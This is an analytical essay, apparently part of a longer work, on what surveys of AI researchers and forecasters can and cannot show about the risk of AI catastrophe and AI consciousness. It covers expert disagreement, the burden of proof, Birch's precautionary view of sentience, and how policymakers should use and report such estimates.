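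The surveys support the narrower claim that most of the philosophers and AI researchers who responded thought the AI systems of 2020 and 2024 were probably not conscious.

### What disagreement proves

A large enough disagreement among experts proves that somebody is wrong, but one side may still be right. The Roman physician Galen, whom Miller cites, therefore went too far when he argued that philosophers lack knowledge because they quarrel, while mathematicians reach agreement.

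In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group's final estimate of the risk from AI (20%) was about 170 times the sceptics' (0.12%). If we could observe 10,000 independent dangers of the same kind, someone who gave each a 20% chance would expect 2,000 catastrophes, and someone who gave each 0.12% would expect 12. No result could make both well calibrated, so at least one estimate is badly wrong.

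Both groups might still be reasonable. People with different information can sensibly give different probabilities, though these participants had spent eight weeks sharing their information. People may also start from different background assumptions. According to Miller, philosophers disagree about whether rational people can disagree permanently for that reason. Even if they can, being reasonable does not make both groups' estimates accurate.

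Averaging the two estimates does not settle the matter, because we have no reason to expect the errors of two camps with opposing assumptions to cancel out. The mean is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.7%. The mean is half the true risk if the worried group is right, and more than 80 times too high if the sceptics are right. The true risk could also be higher than both estimates or lower than both.

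One good argument for the mean is that an outsider who thinks each group is equally likely to be right should put the risk at 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12%, or about 10%. But the equal weighting is the outsider's own judgment and doesn't come from the survey. Someone who gives the worried group a one-in-ten chance of being right should say 2.1%. To choose between those figures, an outsider would have to look at the two groups' arguments.

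## Can a survey shift the burden of proof?

People who can't tell which group of experts is right often adopt a default view and ask the other side to prove its case. Both sides of the argument about AI quote surveys to show that this burden of proof belongs to their opponents, though they don't always mean the same thing by "burden of proof".

### Three burdens

In a debate, the burden of proof determines who has to give reasons first. If a stranger says that a bridge is about to collapse, listeners can reasonably ask why before giving any reason to think it will stand. But if a survey finds that hundreds of engineers have the same worry, listeners can no longer dismiss it by saying that nobody thinks that.

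In law, the burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Prosecutors have to prove guilt, so a defendant goes free if they can't. A drug company has to show that a new medicine is safe, so inconclusive trials keep the medicine off the market. Legislatures and courts assign these burdens, so a survey could shift a burden only by persuading them to change the rule.

In a decision, the burden of proof depends on which error would do more harm. A hotel manager who smells smoke will evacuate the building even if a fire is unlikely, because a needless evacuation does far less harm than a missed fire. A survey could help by estimating how likely the danger is, provided that the estimate is reliable.

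Nobody can currently prove that advanced AI will be safe or that it will be catastrophic. If a legislature put the legal burden of proof on either side, that side would lose, so assigning the burden would largely decide the outcome.

### "Half of AI researchers see a 5% risk, so developers must prove safety"

Written out in full, this argument has three premises:

1. At least half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or more.
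2. The real chance is therefore about 5%.
3. Anyone whose work has a 5% chance of killing everyone must prove that it is safe before continuing.
4. So AI developers must prove that their systems are safe.

The claim about researchers' opinions is roughly right for those who answered ESPAI, but the question also covered severe disempowerment, and a modest response bias could mean that the share among all researchers is below half. Inferring the real chance from their opinions is much harder to justify, because the respondents have no track record on such questions.

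The rule that developers must prove safety is a judgment about who should bear a risk, and ESPAI didn't ask about it. Answers to related questions suggest many respondents would reject it. When Grace and colleagues asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. The survey also described the computer scientist Stuart Russell's concern that an advanced AI would do exactly what people told it, even if that wasn't what they wanted. A majority (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

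A more cautious version of the argument, which doesn't depend on the 5% figure, is that developers should supply evidence of safety because the harm would be enormous and irreversible and nobody has shown that the risk is negligible. This version rests mainly on the size of the possible harm and uses the survey only to show that the concern isn't a fringe one. It doesn't specify how much evidence would be enough. A developer can't prove that the risk is zero, and a claim that it is below one in a million would be as hard to check as a claim that it is 5%.

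### "Most experts don't expect catastrophe, so the alarmed must prove danger"

In September 2016, Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that few real experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey, which AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes in detail. That March, the main American association for AI research had asked 193 of its fellows, researchers with long records of important work, when we would achieve superintelligence, using Nick Bostrom's definition of it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

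| When will we achieve superintelligence? | Share of fellows |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from now | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Inverse reported that 92.5% of experts thought superintelligence would never arrive or was more than 25 years away. In their MIT Technology Review reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that a headline could just as easily have read that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

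Dafoe and Russell objected mainly that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Etzioni had treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and so as no threat. But Russell, who was one of the people giving the warnings, had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe wrote that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

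Dafoe and Russell preferred the survey by Müller and Bostrom, whose recipients included the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 29 of the 100 replied, and the majority would include someone who gave 14% to "on balance bad" and 1% to "extremely bad".

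ESPAI provides better evidence for Etzioni's side, since 68% of respondents thought good outcomes of HLMI more likely than bad ones. With that figure, the argument becomes:

1. Most AI experts think a catastrophe is unlikely.
2. If most experts think a disaster is unlikely, the people who warn of it must prove the danger.
3. They haven't proved it.
4. So we can carry on as if there were no danger.

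The word "unlikely" is the weak point because it covers everything from just under 50% to almost zero. Hardly any airline passengers expect their plane to crash, but that doesn't mean critics must prove a plane unsafe before the airline has to inspect it.

About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were optimistic overall but still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The two arguments therefore rely on some of the same people, who belong both to the majority who see a serious risk and to the majority who expect things to go well. The arguments reach opposite conclusions because they rest on opposite assumptions about who bears the burden of proof, and neither assumption comes from the survey.

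### The burden as a starting probability

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) suggested a more exact way to think about the burden of proof. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, one of ESPAI's funders, was arguing that AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future" would probably arrive this century, and he knew that many readers would find this too wild to believe. He proposed that this reaction usually comes from some simple way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very improbable. That simple view gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to overcome it.

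Probability theory says how much that is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

The table applies this to two of Karnofsky's claims. The 20% comes from an Open Philanthropy report based only on how long people had been trying to build general AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not yet succeeded. The much lower figures come from counting centuries. If humanity's past and future add up to between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, any given century has only a small chance of being the most important.

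| Claim | Starting probability | Karnofsky's estimate | Evidence must multiply the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI arrives by 2100 | 20% | About 67% | 8 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 1,000 | At least 15% | About 180 |
| This is the most important century | 1 in 100,000 | At least 15% | About 18,000 |

The burden of proof therefore depends heavily on the starting point, which people can disagree about as much as they do about the evidence. Karnofsky rejects the lowest figure because modern economic and scientific growth already makes this an unusual century, but he accepts that some burden remains.

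The same formula shows how much a survey could change the odds. Suppose experts have said "this will probably be invented within a century" about 80% of the inventions that did arrive in time and 40% of those that didn't. If they said it about a new invention, the odds of it arriving within a century would double (0.8 ÷ 0.4). If they had said it equally often in both cases, the odds wouldn't change. Estimating these percentages requires a track record, which these experts lack, so nobody knows how far ESPAI's results should move the odds, if at all.

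Karnofsky gives surveys a modest role. He writes that no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims. In a follow-up, *AI Timelines*, he adds that no field of experts studies the question, which involves neuroscience, economics and history as well as AI. He compares relying only on AI researchers to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change. When he summarised his case in an email, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), he cited expert surveys as one of several lines of support.

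Karnofsky also argues against waiting for a consensus. It might come too late, critics are more likely to find flaws in a claim that people take seriously, and anyone who always waits will never be among the first to act on an important problem. These reasons apply equally well to false alarms, and he concedes that most people who say their cause has enormous stakes must be wrong. He proposes comparing the quality of the arguments, which is sensible, but then neither a consensus nor the lack of one does much to show whether a claim is right.

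The burden of proof has shifted since then. Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, recalled in the first post on her Substack that it used to take strong evidence to argue for anything like human-level AI before 2050. An essay from 2016 took 8,500 words to defend a chance of just over 10% by 2036. Surveys probably had little to do with the shift, because ESPAI's combined date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. People could see for themselves what AI systems could now do.

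### Precaution and machine consciousness

Arguments about conscious machines mostly concern which error is worse. *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 had a brain inflammation that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her carers presumed she was unconscious and explained nothing to her. When she could communicate again, she described how frightening and painful it had been to have her airway suctioned.

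Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. His argument runs as follows:

1. We have a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, including through negligence or recklessness.
2. Some systems are "sentience candidates". The evidence shows a realistic possibility that they are sentient, and is good enough to help people identify risks and design precautions.
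3. It is negligent or reckless to make decisions that could cause a sentience candidate to suffer without considering which precautions would be proportionate.

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking whether a being is a sentience candidate instead of whether it is sentient. A cook who doubts that crabs feel anything would still have to learn about the evidence and consider stunning them before boiling them. This resembles a legal burden, since "nobody has proved that crabs are sentient" is not a defence.

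Birch identifies a "realistic possibility" by looking for agreement about which theories have enough evidence to matter in practice, even if scientists disagree about which is true. The term does not refer to a probability or a percentage of experts. For animals, he lists five positions, from one that limits sentience to primates to one that could include insects. He excludes the view that sentience requires language, because people who temporarily lose language after a brain injury can later describe what they experienced.

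A survey could test whether this agreement exists by asking researchers which positions deserve to be taken seriously, rather than which one they accept. Francken and colleagues came close when they asked which theories were promising, and more than half of their respondents chose global workspace theory. Birch proposes treating an AI system as a sentience candidate if it turns out to have developed something like a global workspace on its own. People who can examine a particular system should judge whether it has one.

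*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long also argue that we should give some moral consideration to any being with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will pass that threshold by 2030. They compare ignoring such a chance to drunk driving, which is wrong even though most drunk drivers get home safely. The consideration could be slight, since a being with a 10% chance of being conscious might get a tenth of the usual weight.

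Survey estimates appear to exceed Sebo and Long's 0.1% threshold easily. The AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave a median probability of 1% that a conscious AI already existed in 2024. But surveys are least reliable for very small probabilities, so Sebo and Long's case is stronger if it rests on how hard it is to be certain. Someone who gives only a 10% chance that the right software is enough for consciousness, and a 5% chance that a system will have that software by 2030, already puts the chance of a conscious AI by then at 0.5%.

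Precaution has drawbacks too. Nature's *Can AI feel distress?*, a review of Birch's book, warns that if we are too quick to recognise sentience, people will lose freedoms needlessly. The philosopher Tomasz Zuradzki asks Birch to justify better, for each kind of case, why avoiding the mistake of overlooking sentience should take priority. Even small moral weights can add up. If a company ran ten million copies of a system and each counted as a thousandth of a person, together they would count as much as 10,000 people.

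Sebo and Long accept that treating objects as conscious beings could harm people, and that protecting AI systems might conflict with controlling them, but they think it is usually worse to treat a conscious being as an object. Birch wants citizens' panels to decide which precautions are proportionate, and accepts that sometimes none may be. But he also suggests licensing any company whose work creates even a small risk of producing a sentience candidate, which would impose a burden. We can't learn from a survey of consciousness researchers whether that burden is justified, because the answer depends on how much we value what we would lose through each mistake.

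### Neither side is obviously wrong

In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel uses expert opinion more modestly, in a "sociological argument" against anyone who thinks it obvious that AI won't be conscious soon. Several leading theorists take the possibility seriously, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who in 2023 argued for roughly 25% confidence in conscious AI within a decade. They may be wrong, but they are unlikely to have missed a simple point that would settle the matter. Schwitzgebel makes the same argument against anyone who thinks conscious AI is obviously imminent, since the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Ned Block, among others, think it is far off, if possible at all.

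He also cites the survey by Dreksler and colleagues but misdescribes the result. He writes that 25% of the AI researchers expected AI consciousness within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. Those figures are the median probabilities the researchers gave, not shares of researchers. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, which requires only that a good number of informed people be on each side.

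The argument would fail if Schwitzgebel were using it to estimate a probability, because a claim that isn't obviously false could have a 1% or a 90% chance of being true.

### What a survey can refute

According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, people once dismissed worries about AI as the work of "random Internet crackpots". After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and others expressed concern, skeptics said instead that no real experts in the field were worried. In AI Impacts' account of its methods, Katja Grace says that refuting this belief is one of her main reasons for surveying researchers.

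ESPAI refutes the claim that no serious researcher is alarmed, and the survey's flaws hardly affect that conclusion. In 2023, about 1,000 published AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. People who didn't respond can't reduce that number, however little they worry. Even if nine-tenths of the 1,000 had misunderstood the question or exaggerated, 100 would remain. The survey also refutes the opposite claim, that every serious researcher is alarmed, because more than 1,100 respondents put the chance below 5%.

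A survey can shift the burden in a debate, because each side then has to answer the other's arguments instead of denying that qualified people make them. But requiring developers to prove safety because the risk is 5%, or critics to prove danger because the risk is tiny, depends on knowing how large the risk is. The survey doesn't establish that, since a thousand researchers could be worried whether the true chance was 20% or one in a million.

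## How should policy use these surveys?

Most people in government will never read a survey of AI researchers. They will hear one number from it in a speech or a news story, often without being told what the question was.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known example comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI. According to *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the technology critic Tristan Harris made one of its figures the main argument of a popular talk. His website said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct "from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark, citing the survey in *Time*, wrote that half the field put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% or more.

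AI Impacts wrote to about 4,270 researchers, and 738 took part. The median answer was 10% among the 162 asked about losing control of AI and 5% among another 149 asked about AI advances in general. Harris cited the right question, but he left out "severe disempowerment" and described half of the respondents as half of the field. Tegmark also applied the 10% to AI in general, although fewer than half of the respondents to that question gave a figure that high.

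Some critics made a different mistake. Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* objected that so few people had answered the two questions, and quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's count of only 81 who gave 10% or more. The article about Harris and Tegmark called this a response rate of 4%. But AI Impacts had randomly assigned the other respondents different questions, so they hadn't refused to answer these two.

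A random sample of 162 respondents is enough to estimate all the respondents' views to within about eight percentage points. On a separate question, 48% of the 559 people who answered put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 10% or more. "Half" therefore fairly describes the people who replied to the survey, but we don't know whether it describes the five in six who didn't.

Journalists simplified the 2023 results too. Scientific American noted that the headlines were all variations on researchers thinking there was a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, as if they had agreed on a figure. Gizmodo reported that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance of a bad outcome, but the survey had a much stronger finding, that 48% of them gave at least a 5% chance.

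AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns against another misreading, that a median of 5% means 5% of researchers expect disaster. A campaigner could easily have found a bigger number on the same page, which reports that the 2022 respondents gave, on average, a 31% chance that AI would make the world markedly worse.

### How official reports use expert opinion

Official reports have been more cautious. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, governments commissioned an international scientific report on AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), cites the Center for AI Safety's signed statement when discussing what losing control of AI could lead to. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) quotes that edition's finding that some experts consider loss of control implausible and others consider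 it likely. The Singapore report treats this disagreement as a reason to develop better ways of assessing the risk.

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), still gives no probability in its key findings on loss of control. It says there that expert opinion "varies greatly", and attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it.

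The 2026 edition does quote probabilities for progress in AI. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, six years' worth of AI progress would happen within two. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. For the state of AI in 2030, the report presents four scenarios from the OECD, ranging from progress stalling to AI that matches or surpasses people at mental tasks. It describes all four as plausible but doesn't identify the most likely one.

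Readers can soon check short-term forecasts of AI capabilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that, if the trend continued, AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027, with an 80% success rate. By May 2026, METR had already measured a task length of about three hours. A government relying on that projection could have seen within months that progress was faster than expected, but it will never be able to correct an estimate of extinction risk this way.

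*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites ESPAI for a claim the survey can support, that many AI researchers think losing control of AI could be as severe as human extinction. The paper adds that opinions on the probability vary.

Public debate relies more on individuals. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within ten years at over 10%. It also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10–20% and Elon Musk's of up to 20%. Journalists choose whom to quote, so these three estimates are a worse guide to the field's views than even a survey with a low response rate.

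### The case for ignoring the numbers

In July 2026, the UN (2026) released the first report of its scientific panel on AI and said that governments were making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of extinction risk don't help with such decisions. (Both later contributed to the 2026 international report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as an adviser.)

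Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom. If it stops a company from releasing a model openly because experts see a 5% risk, the company can ask where the 5% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think the government has only three ways to answer.

One way to estimate a risk is to look at similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

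Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. This works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI forecasters have no comparable model. Some estimate how much computing power AI would need to match a human brain, but those estimates don't show whether people could control such an AI.

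That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. A quarter of the XPT's AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to help computers run faster.

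Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster who can't explain a judgment, because skill at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible on alien landings. They also argue that scores can't reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show reliably who is better.

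That number is so large because they assume the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Organisers could therefore detect the habit with questions about ordinary rare events, such as extreme weather. But nobody will ever have 1,000 resolved questions about events like human extinction, so the objection still holds for the estimates that matter here.

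Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that present combined numbers without the reasoning behind them. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can earn a track record.

### Policy guesses anyway

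Katja Grace accepts that her survey's results are rough estimates rather than reliable forecasts. But in AI Impacts' account of its methods, she argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. When there is no trustworthy model, she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. She says the best response to her results is often to urgently analyze the question more carefully, rather than to act on the exact numbers.

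Ezra Karger made a related point to Rodriguez and Harris. In congressional hearings and workshops, people take it for granted that the risk from AI is big enough to discuss, but rarely say how big they think it is. Once someone publishes a number, others can say they are much more or much less worried, and explain why. Karger compares this with the surveys of inflation forecasts that the US has run since the 1960s. The comparison supports regular surveys, but anyone can check inflation forecasts against the figures governments regularly publish, and surveys of extinction risk lack such a check.

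Narayanan and Kapoor would rather people state their worries in words than in numbers. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Her remark shows that people interpret the same number very differently, but words are no clearer. Members of a science advisory board at the US Environmental Protection Agency differed by a factor of about 10,000 on the lowest probability that "likely" could mean.

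A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, they can't be confident in their claims that restricting AI is unnecessary and that it would make the danger worse. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high.

Grace and Karger are right that leaving out the number doesn't remove the guess, since "negligible" is also an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a survey's median can't justify imposing large burdens on people who reject that estimate. Karger partly agrees and says policymakers find it hard to rely on a "black box number" and easier to use an analysis that explains what drives the risk.

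### Working through one decision

A researcher in risk analysis, quoted on Gary Marcus' Substack, suggests starting with the decision, because the probability of doom matters only for particular choices. Suppose a measure costs *C* and would reduce an expected loss by a fraction *f*. If the disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, the measure is worth taking when p × f × L is greater than C, or:

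p > C/(fL)

Here is an example with invented costs. A disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output. A testing programme would cost $10 billion and a broad restriction on AI development would cost $200 billion, and each would cut the expected loss by 10%. The testing programme is worth its cost if the risk of disaster is above 0.1%, and the restriction if it is above 2%.

| Estimate of the risk | Expected saving | Testing, $10 billion | Restriction, $200 billion |
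|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | $38 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 3% (XPT AI experts) | $300 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 5% (ESPAI) | $500 billion | Worth it | Worth it |

All the estimates support the testing programme, so a government can decide on it without knowing which estimate is best. Whether they support the restriction depends on which survey the government uses, and none of the surveys is reliable enough to justify choosing it over the others.

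All three estimates could also be too high. If the true risk is a quarter of the superforecasters' figure, even the testing programme narrowly fails. The college graduates who answered in the "1 in X" format gave a median of 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which would rule out both measures.

The three estimates don't describe the same event either. The XPT figures are for human extinction by 2100, while ESPAI's 5% includes severe disempowerment and has no time limit. Someone could consistently answer 3% to the first question and 5% to the second. A real analysis would need to choose one outcome and one period, and estimate the loss from that outcome in that period.

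The value chosen for *L*, the assumed loss, can matter more than the survey. For human extinction, $100 trillion is far too low. If the loss were 100 times as large, the restriction would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.02%, and the superforecasters' estimate would support it too. With a large enough loss, almost any measure looks worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward justifies believing in God.

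The measure's effect, *f*, is also a guess. If testing reduced the expected loss by only 1%, its threshold would rise to 1%, and some survey estimates would be above it and others below. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that people who estimate the probability of doom rarely say what precautions they assume. If respondents already expected governments to test AI systems, their answers include the benefit of testing, and subtracting it again would count it twice.

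The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues deals with this better than most, because it asked experts for probabilities with and without extra precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% without the precautions and still above 10% with them, so the experts expected the precautions to remove at most about half of that risk. That estimate covers a whole package of measures, but a government would need one for the specific measure it was considering.

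*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a risk of doom a benevolent planner should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. Its model splits the risk into four probabilities, and according to the paper, nobody appears to have asked experts to estimate any of them.

### Morgan's advice on asking experts

Other fields have long used expert judgment in policy. M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has questioned experts on climate change and nuclear power. He set out his advice in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014) and summarised it in a talk the same year, *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He warns against using expert elicitation as a cheap substitute for research, though it can help when a decision can't wait.

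Morgan's first condition is that somebody must be able to predict the answer. Knowing a lot about a subject isn't enough, and he is most doubtful about questions that depend on how people and societies will behave. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe depend heavily on such behavior, and nobody has shown that they can tell whether a machine is conscious.

Morgan also wants interviewers to challenge experts instead of just recording their answers. He gives the example of a colleague who says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute trip and a missed flight, and raises the maximum to 65. Morgan asks for the best estimate last, because people who start with one tend to stay too close to it. He often brings a junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature and can point out studies the expert may have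 forgotten. ESPAI uses an online form, which can't do any of this.

Morgan chooses experts who cover all the main schools of thought, rather than a representative sample, and usually shows their answers separately. He warns that if experts rely on different theories, a combined answer may not represent what any of them thinks. This warning applies especially to machine consciousness. ESPAI's design is right for finding out what AI researchers think, but Morgan's is better for finding out what the risk might be and why.

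Elicitation specialists disagree about whom to ask. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, if they had to trust either. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends choosing people who know the subject over people trained in probability, and preferring questions about things an expert might observe directly. It also found that almost none of the methods recommended in guidelines have much evidence behind them, so a government can't settle the matter by following an official procedure.

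### What a survey report should disclose

William Sutherland and Mark Burgman argue in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only* that policymakers use expert opinions as if they were data, and should therefore examine them as critically as data. To make that possible, a report on a survey should include:

- the full question, with the outcome, the time limit and any assumptions about precautions
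- how many people the organisers invited, how many saw the question and how many answered it
- the median, the mean and the range of the middle half of answers, for each group of experts
- the results for every wording the organisers tried
- respondents' scores on similar resolved questions, or a statement that they have none
- the main reasons respondents gave for high and low answers
- who paid for the survey and who wrote the questions, with the anonymous data

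Saeri and colleagues do much of this. They published their data, and they disclose that an Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design. They also explain in a footnote that their percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that 10% is only a convenient reference level. But the abstract leads with the number of risks above 10%. A busy official will probably read only the abstract, so the explanation should appear there too.

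The study also shows why the full question matters. The experts rated risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the harm scales covered harm to AI systems. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question rather than a view on the importance of AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main chart and explained the problem. Without the explanation, a policymaker could have mistaken the ratings for expert opinion on how much AI welfare matters.
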